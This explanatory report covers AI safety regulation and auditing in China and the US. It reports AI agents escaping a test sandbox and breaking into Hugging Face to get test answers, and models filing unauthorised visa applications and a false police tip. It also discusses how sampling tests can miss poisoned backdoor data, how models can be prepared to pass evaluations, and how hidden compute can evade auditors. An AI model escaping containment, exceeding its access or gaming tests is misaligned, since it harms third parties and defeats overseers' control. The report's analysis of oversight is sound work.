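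Data labelers need training and an assessment, and nobody may both label and review the same task. Every label meant to make the model safer needs approval from at least one reviewer.

During training, the provider must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality. After an important update, it must organise another in-house assessment. Once the service is live, the provider has to accept complaints, keep backups and give users an easy way to stop their input from being used for training. If the provider offers an options menu for this, users should be able to reach the setting in no more than four clicks.

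API providers must put their service's limitations, the personal information it collects and a summary of its models in the documentation.

### The samples and the pass marks

An appendix describes how to test these requirements. These are the main numerical tests:

| What the assessor tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
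| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model that refused everything would pass the first of the last two tests but fail the second. The second test's questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a provider can't pass it by making its model avoid them.

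The assessor draws the 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, which needs monthly updates. The bank must cover all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. A separate library of at least 10,000 keywords needs weekly updates.

### One test worked through

If the assessor asks the model 1,000 questions and people check the answers, the model passes if no more than 100 answers are bad.

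With 100 bad answers, the best estimate of the failure rate is 10%. If the questions are a random sample from a much larger collection of similar ones, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. The true rate for such questions is then probably between about 8% and 12%. The chance of passing depends on the true rate as follows:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
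|---|---|
| 8% | 99% |
| 9% | 88% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 11% | 17% |
| 12% | 3% |

The test therefore separates a model that fails 8% of the time from one that fails 12% well, but the result for a model close to the pass mark depends on chance. It doesn't measure how often ordinary users get a bad answer, because the assessor chooses questions to cover the 31 risks and most users ask about other things.

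The 90% mark applies to the model's output before any filtering. A live service that also filters its answers may do better, so the mark is less lenient than it looks.

The total can also hide a complete failure on one subject. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains only 20 about trade secrets, a random half of the bank will include about ten of them. A model that disclosed a secret every time would lose about one percentage point. An insurer concerned about this risk would need a separate result for each risk.

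### Access, suppliers and monitoring

The standard contains much less about intruders. Its main access rule requires the provider to separate the computers that train the model from those that answer requests, to prevent leaks and improper access. The provider can use separate machines or software, such as a list of which systems may connect. The standard doesn't mention API keys, two-factor authentication, encryption of the weights or a cap on requests. A provider must announce that it will suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal content, but it chooses how many attempts lead to suspension. This rule wouldn't affect someone who asks ordinary coding questions to distill the model.

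The provider must regularly audit the security of its code and development frameworks, paying particular attention to flaws in open-source software. It must also check the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour. These rules address the kind of weakness that let attackers into LiteLLM. A provider that buys training data needs a contract and supporting evidence of the data's source, quality and safety. The standard grew out of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from SAC/TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. That document required a supply-chain security assessment of the hardware and software underlying a model, but the final standard has no separate clause on such assessments.

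The standard requires providers to continuously monitor what users send for injection attacks, data theft and inputs designed to cause model errors. Providers must also have an emergency plan and enough monitoring staff for the size of the service.

The assessor checks most of this by reading documents. For monitoring, the assessor confirms that the provider has a system for detecting malicious inputs, with logs. The method doesn't include a test attack to see whether the system detects it. It also doesn't include a scan from the internet, and 1,000 test questions would not have found a database like the one DeepSeek left open.

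### A recommended standard with legal force behind it

The "T" in GB/T marks the standard as recommended, as does its catalogue entry, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), so breaking it is not in itself an offence. But Article 17 is binding, and according to its introduction, the standard is meant to support filing, registration and testing. A provider that needs a filing would take a considerable risk by ignoring the standard's criteria. If a provider breaks the Measures, regulators can punish it under China's cybersecurity and data laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

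The 90% threshold for answers and the 5% limit for data sources are "shall" requirements in the main text. The sample sizes, the 96% and 98% thresholds for training data, and the thresholds for refusals are in an appendix "for reference", so a provider has more room to argue for another method.

In its introduction to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), CSET says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

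### The case for and against pass marks

A numerical threshold prevents some disputes, such as the one over "reasonable" security that undid the FTC's order against LabMD. A provider knows the threshold before it launches, and another assessor can repeat the test with the same questions. People may still disagree about whether a particular answer harms the national image, so the assessor also needs written rules for judging answers.

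A provider can prepare its model for the test, and a provider that assesses itself also writes the questions. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but it doesn't require different questions for the final assessment. Suppose the model has practised on 60% of the test questions. If it fails 2% of those and 20% of the new ones, its overall failure rate is 9.2%, so it would probably pass. Updating the questions monthly helps only if the new ones differ substantially from the old ones. An outside assessor with a secret set of questions would be a better safeguard.

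Attackers also reword forbidden requests and try again. If each version has an independent 10% chance of working, someone who tries 22 versions has about a 90% chance that at least one will work. New attacks may not resemble anything in the question bank.

Sampling is weakest against rare, deliberate faults. If someone hid 250 poisoned documents among 100 million, a sample of 4,000 would have about a 1% chance of containing one, so the dataset could score 99.9% and still give the model a backdoor.

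The police inspections of 2026 give some support to the critics. The police bureau found that most operators of filed services concentrated on reducing wrong output from their models, and lacked verifiable controls over outputs and the movement and use of data. It called filing an entry procedure and "not proof of security". The inspectors also found that companies commonly bought security equipment they didn't use and announced policies they didn't follow. A company with limited time will naturally work first on the requirements that are scored, but the findings don't prove that the pass marks caused the imbalance, since the law itself puts heavy emphasis on content.

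The bureau wants companies to be able to trace where their data came from and explain what they used it for. It also warned that if a company can't prove it carried out a policy, that policy may be used against the company as evidence of poor management. Auditors would call this the difference between a control's design and its operation.

### What changed in 2026

The regulator was still filing services under the 2023 Measures in November, but it also had new rules to apply. Interim measures on AI companions, issued by five departments, took effect on 15 July, as 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) reports. They cover services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction. Providers must remind users that they are talking to an AI and be able to warn them of excessive dependence. An insurer's customer-service chatbot falls outside these rules unless it offers continuing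 emotional interaction.

Enforcement also increased. A national campaign that began in April has targeted companies that failed to file or register their models, according to 法商实验室's *D@ta｜中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). In the campaign's second phase, the regulator told the companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, four of the leading Chinese chatbots, to check their own services and improve how they block harmful content involving minors. 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026) reports that the campaign removed more than 5.6 million illegal items.

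The standards committee's AI security group met in Shanghai on 18 July, and 每日新闻摘录's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026) reported that more AI security standards, covering six fields, would soon go out for public comment.

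## Outside auditors for leading US AI companies

China's standard mostly tests what a model writes, but OpenAI had to answer for its models' actions in July 2026, when AI agents it was testing broke into the model hub Hugging Face. AI agents are programs in which a model uses software tools with little human direction.

According to City & State Pennsylvania (2026), OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable, unreleased model. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access, but the models found a way to connect. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) that about 700 agents carried out the attack and that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. The agents got into five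 customer datasets.

OpenAI said the incident affected no customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data. The owners of the five datasets may have had no contract with OpenAI, in which case they couldn't have asked for its SOC 2 report or a right to audit. A report on the API might not have covered the test environment anyway.

### The state inquiries and California's lawsuit

Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI on 3 August to preserve its records of the incident, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. They wrote that the company might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general demanded documents on 20 August, and California's, Rob Bonta, did the same on 30 September. By then, the FTC was conducting its own inquiry.

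Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which protects rights that a whole community shares. It accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, failing to monitor its experiments and misleading the public about its safety practices. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

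The complaint's easiest allegation to check is that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI may have had a reason for leaving out the rest, such as a narrower definition of an incident. An auditor would ask for the full list, the definition and the name of whoever decided what to publish.

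An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with such behaviour, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He added that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory had found. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents, which bears on whether the suit is fair but doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards were good enough or that its statements were accurate.

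The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be 700 × 2 × $2,500, or $3.5 million. If it counted 53 undisclosed incidents instead, the penalty would be $265,000. Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations, which could cost it far more.

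The complaint also asks for binding orders to end the unlawful practices and the nuisance. None of the remedies Xinhua lists is an audit, but a settlement could still include one, as the FTC's settlement with Illuminate did.

### The White House accord

By then, OpenAI had promised to hire an outside auditor without a court order. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. December's announcement lists SpaceX, which owns xAI, instead of xAI.

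*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks in the two-page document. First, the company sets up controls to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use. These should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls, the internal team, and the outside auditor or evaluator.

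The accord gave no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December, and the White House published them that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that monitors the safety of its models |
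| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan and timetable for its technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the board committee that reviews compliance |

All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a news report that calls the accord "nonbinding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

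A public promise can still lead to action by the FTC, whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force. If a company announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no auditor had examined them, the FTC could treat the announcement as deceptive, as it did with Illuminate's claim about encryption. But a deception case requires a provably false claim, and "we have hired an external auditor" could be true of a firm that had only signed a contract.

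### What the accord leaves open

The dates are in an awkward order, because the companies will hire their auditors a month before the internal standards for judging their controls are due. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, identified a similar problem in a federal framework that OpenAI had proposed. The paper found that the framework listed duties, including outside audits, without mentioning earlier steps that some of them depended on.

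An auditor could use the first month to learn how the company works and comment on its draft standards, but too much help would create the conflict of interest that California's audit rules are meant to prevent.

Each company also writes its own standards, so two companies could pass under different rules. One might block its agents from the internet during hacking tests, while another might let them connect with a manager's approval. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The government may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Until one of these efforts produces a written standard, favourable audit results will be of little use for comparing companies.

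The published commitments set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet its December deadline and still have no audit result a year later. They also don't settle how much the auditors may see, who is qualified to audit, what happens if a company fails its audit, or whether anyone outside the company will read the report.

The accord also deals more with how models behave than with how companies protect their customers. The controls Mascellino lists don't mention API keys, rate limits or access to prompts. An auditor might examine the theft of model weights as a cybersecurity risk, but the list doesn't require it. As under the EU's code, the insurer would have to find out some other way who can read its claim letters. If it bought Claude through Amazon's cloud or GPT through Microsoft's, a company that hasn't signed the accord would run part of the service.

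### What the government wants companies to report

In late September, Anthropic discovered that some of its models had used government and other systems without permission during tests. One had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. A department official said that nobody had processed the applications and that the model hadn't hacked any of the department's systems. Another model had given Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide.

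The task force responded on 9 October with a statement, printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force tells AI companies to immediately report incidents involving their models, cooperate with federal and state police, repair any damage and add safeguards against a repeat, and it calls this process "not optional".

The statement doesn't define an incident, specify how many hours "immediately" allows, name a penalty or cite a statute. It is therefore a demand from powerful officials, not a regulation that a company could look up and follow. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls it a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

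The definition matters because many events could count. The visa applications involved no break-in, so a rule limited to hacking would have missed them. A rule covering every unintended action could produce an enormous number of reports. Dempsey cites one account of tens of thousands of incidents across the leading laboratories.

The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions). The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Companies therefore have to write their internal standards before they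 know what the task force will decide.

A separate federal law, CIRCIA, will require certain operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24, as Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) explains. But the detailed rule was still awaiting White House review in November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). The rule was also designed for attacks on a company's own systems. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents carried out the attack and also intruded into OpenAI's research network.

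### Published promises or auditors on the premises

California has gone further than the federal government by putting some duties into law. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering. The framework must also describe how the company uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require it to hire an auditor. The company may remove trade secrets and details that would weaken its security if published. It can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework.

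The law also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Stolen weights count as such an incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might not count. The lawsuit, as Xinhua describes it, relies on older and broader laws.

Under SB 53, the public can read what a company says it does. If a company promises in its framework that only approved staff can read the model weights, readers can't tell whether unapproved accounts can read them too. The state could find out by investigating, but it would need a reason to do so.

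A bill reported in December would change that. According to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026), California lawmakers want to station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. These auditors could compare the promise with the access list on any working day. They could also notice temporary changes that a yearly visit might miss, such as the week in which LiteLLM relaxed its rule for approving releases.

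Keeping auditors on-site full time has drawbacks. After two years of sharing an office with the engineers, an auditor may find it harder to write a report that delays their next model. The auditor will also have learned many of the company's secrets. How well a law requiring on-site auditors worked would depend on who appointed them, what they could inspect and whom they could tell.

### Four levels of assurance

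*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts verify leading developers' claims about safety and security, using information that the public can't see. The audits would cover misuse of models, unintended behaviour, harmful social effects and information security, including theft of a model or of customers' data. Reports described as independent audits can deserve very different amounts of trust, so the paper also proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show the difference.

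| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | Properties of a particular system | The best current practice; recommended for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | More confidential records, and less of the company's word | Risks across the company as well as in one system | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
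| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | Conclusions about the company's systems, processes and risks that depend less on its honesty | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose serious deception | That the company hasn't deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. That access can include a model's internals, the training process, records of how the company used its computers, minutes of its safety decisions, and interviews with staff.

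In the case of the Hugging Face intrusion, an AAL-1 auditor could have tested GPT-5.6 Sol and read OpenAI's description of its test environment, but would have had to accept much of that description without checking it. With AAL-2 access, the auditor could also have read internal incident reports, questioned the engineers and compared the 80 incidents with the 27 that OpenAI disclosed.

An auditor could also search the raw test records instead of relying on the company's list. If 3% of test runs contained an unreported escape, a random sample of 100 runs would include at least one such run about 95% of the time (1 − 0.97^100). This depends on the auditor getting all the records, and only at AAL-4 could the auditor rule out that the company had deleted or altered the relevant ones.

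The attack also supports the case for auditing whole companies, because an auditor who looked only at OpenAI's products would have had no reason to examine a network used for internal tests. Brundage and colleagues had warned six months earlier that a model can cause harm even if its developer never offers it to the public.

### Why the top two levels are out of reach

Brundage and colleagues judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally possible, and call for research and trials at the leading companies. This is partly because it is hard to prove that nothing is missing.

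A company could train a powerful model without its auditor's knowledge by hiding a twentieth of its AI chips. If it owned 100,000 chips and told the auditor about 95,000, the other 5,000 could together reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for the most capable models, in about 58 days. This assumes each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

An auditor could look for missing chips by comparing purchase records with electricity bills and counting the machines, but these checks wouldn't show what the chips had computed. To learn that, the auditor could use the company's own logs, which the company might have edited, or watch the computation, which would expose the company's secrets. A reliable method would have to show what the chips did without relying on the company's word or revealing everything else on them. Researchers have ideas for this, but auditors can't yet buy a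 tool that does it across a whole company.

Such an audit would be hard to organise because it would never really end. A conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because the developer keeps changing the model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. If an auditor finds on 1 March that a test network has no internet access, and an engineer opens a connection on 10 March, the finding should lapse that day. The company would need automatic monitoring to detect the change and an auditor available to review it.

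### What level the accord could reach

The accord does not guarantee even AAL-1. Most outside assessments in early 2026 used public information and products that anyone could try, so an auditor who did the same would be following common practice. A company that gave its auditor internal documents and a good test account could reach AAL-1 in 2027.

The accord takes a step towards AAL-2 because it calls for the auditor to assess a company's controls as well as its models, and for the results to go to a board committee that can demand repairs. A company that also opened its incident records and let the auditor choose the samples would be well on the way to AAL-2. But each company decides how far to go, and companies with more to hide have less reason to volunteer.

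The companies also had only 28 days from the December meeting to hire their auditors, and few organisations know both how to audit and how to evaluate an advanced model. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the most urgent problems is how to expand the AI auditing profession quickly without lowering its quality. Six companies looking for an auditor in the same month may have to choose between security firms new to AI evaluation and AI evaluators new to auditing.

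Governments could give companies a stronger reason to accept deeper audits. One of the paper's proposals is to make an audit a condition of selling AI to public bodies, with stricter requirements for uses such as health and defence. A company could legally refuse the audit, but it would then be unable to sell to those bodies.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

The accord calls for an independent auditor, but each company hires its own. If an audit firm has four clients that pay equally, losing one over a harsh report would cost it a quarter of its income. That risk can affect how the firm words its conclusion. Accountants who sign SOC 2 reports face the same pressure, but they usually have many more clients.

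Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit. They also propose standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. People who moved between an AI company and an audit firm would have to wait before working on matters involving their former employer.

They also want an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. One possibility is a common fund that the six companies would pay into according to their size. A separate body would assign the auditors and pay them from the fund. A company that disliked a report could then complain, but it couldn't switch to another auditor. But the same problem would return if the companies controlled that body.

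Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. The paper proposes a nonprofit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants who audit American listed companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Such a body might have helped in the Delve affair, where nobody with these powers had publicly checked whether the auditors tested anything.

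More auditing could mean more work for people who make these arguments. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments. The paper's contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models, and of a company that insures AI risks. But their proposals would also subject auditors to disclosure rules, waiting periods and the possible loss of accreditation, which is harder to explain as self-interest.

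### Keeping the secrets that auditors see

An auditor with deep access is one more insider who could leak a company's secrets. Stopping auditors from copying files isn't enough, because ideas can also leak in conversation. A firm that audited three of the six companies would also hold a list of unrepaired weaknesses at each, and a thief might find the auditor easier to break into than the companies themselves.

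The simplest protection is to show each auditor less. For example, an auditor can run the earlier tests of who can read the weights using only the access list and the log, and can compare hashes without taking a copy of the model.

For questions that require sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see it, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If each person with access had a 0.1% chance of leaking something in a year, a team of 20 would have about a 2% chance of at least one leak, and a team of four about 0.4%. But the smaller team would have fewer people to notice a mistake.

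They also suggest using AI to analyse or summarise material that is too sensitive to share. A program could read 5,000 confidential incident reports and give the auditor only the totals. That protects the reports, but if the company supplied the program, the auditor would again be relying on the company. The auditor could check the program's classifications by reading a random 100 of the reports on site.

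The European Commission will face the same choices if it uses its power to have experts examine a provider's systems. Regulators and private auditors cannot avoid these choices by forgoing all access, because the firm would then be checking itself.

Secrecy also limits what reaches the public. Under the paper's proposal, directors and executives would get the full report, regulators would get it in some cases, and everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. The insurer would be in the last group and would need the summary to state which systems the auditor examined, at what assurance level, and which changes would make the findings lapse. The accord doesn't require a company to publish any of this.
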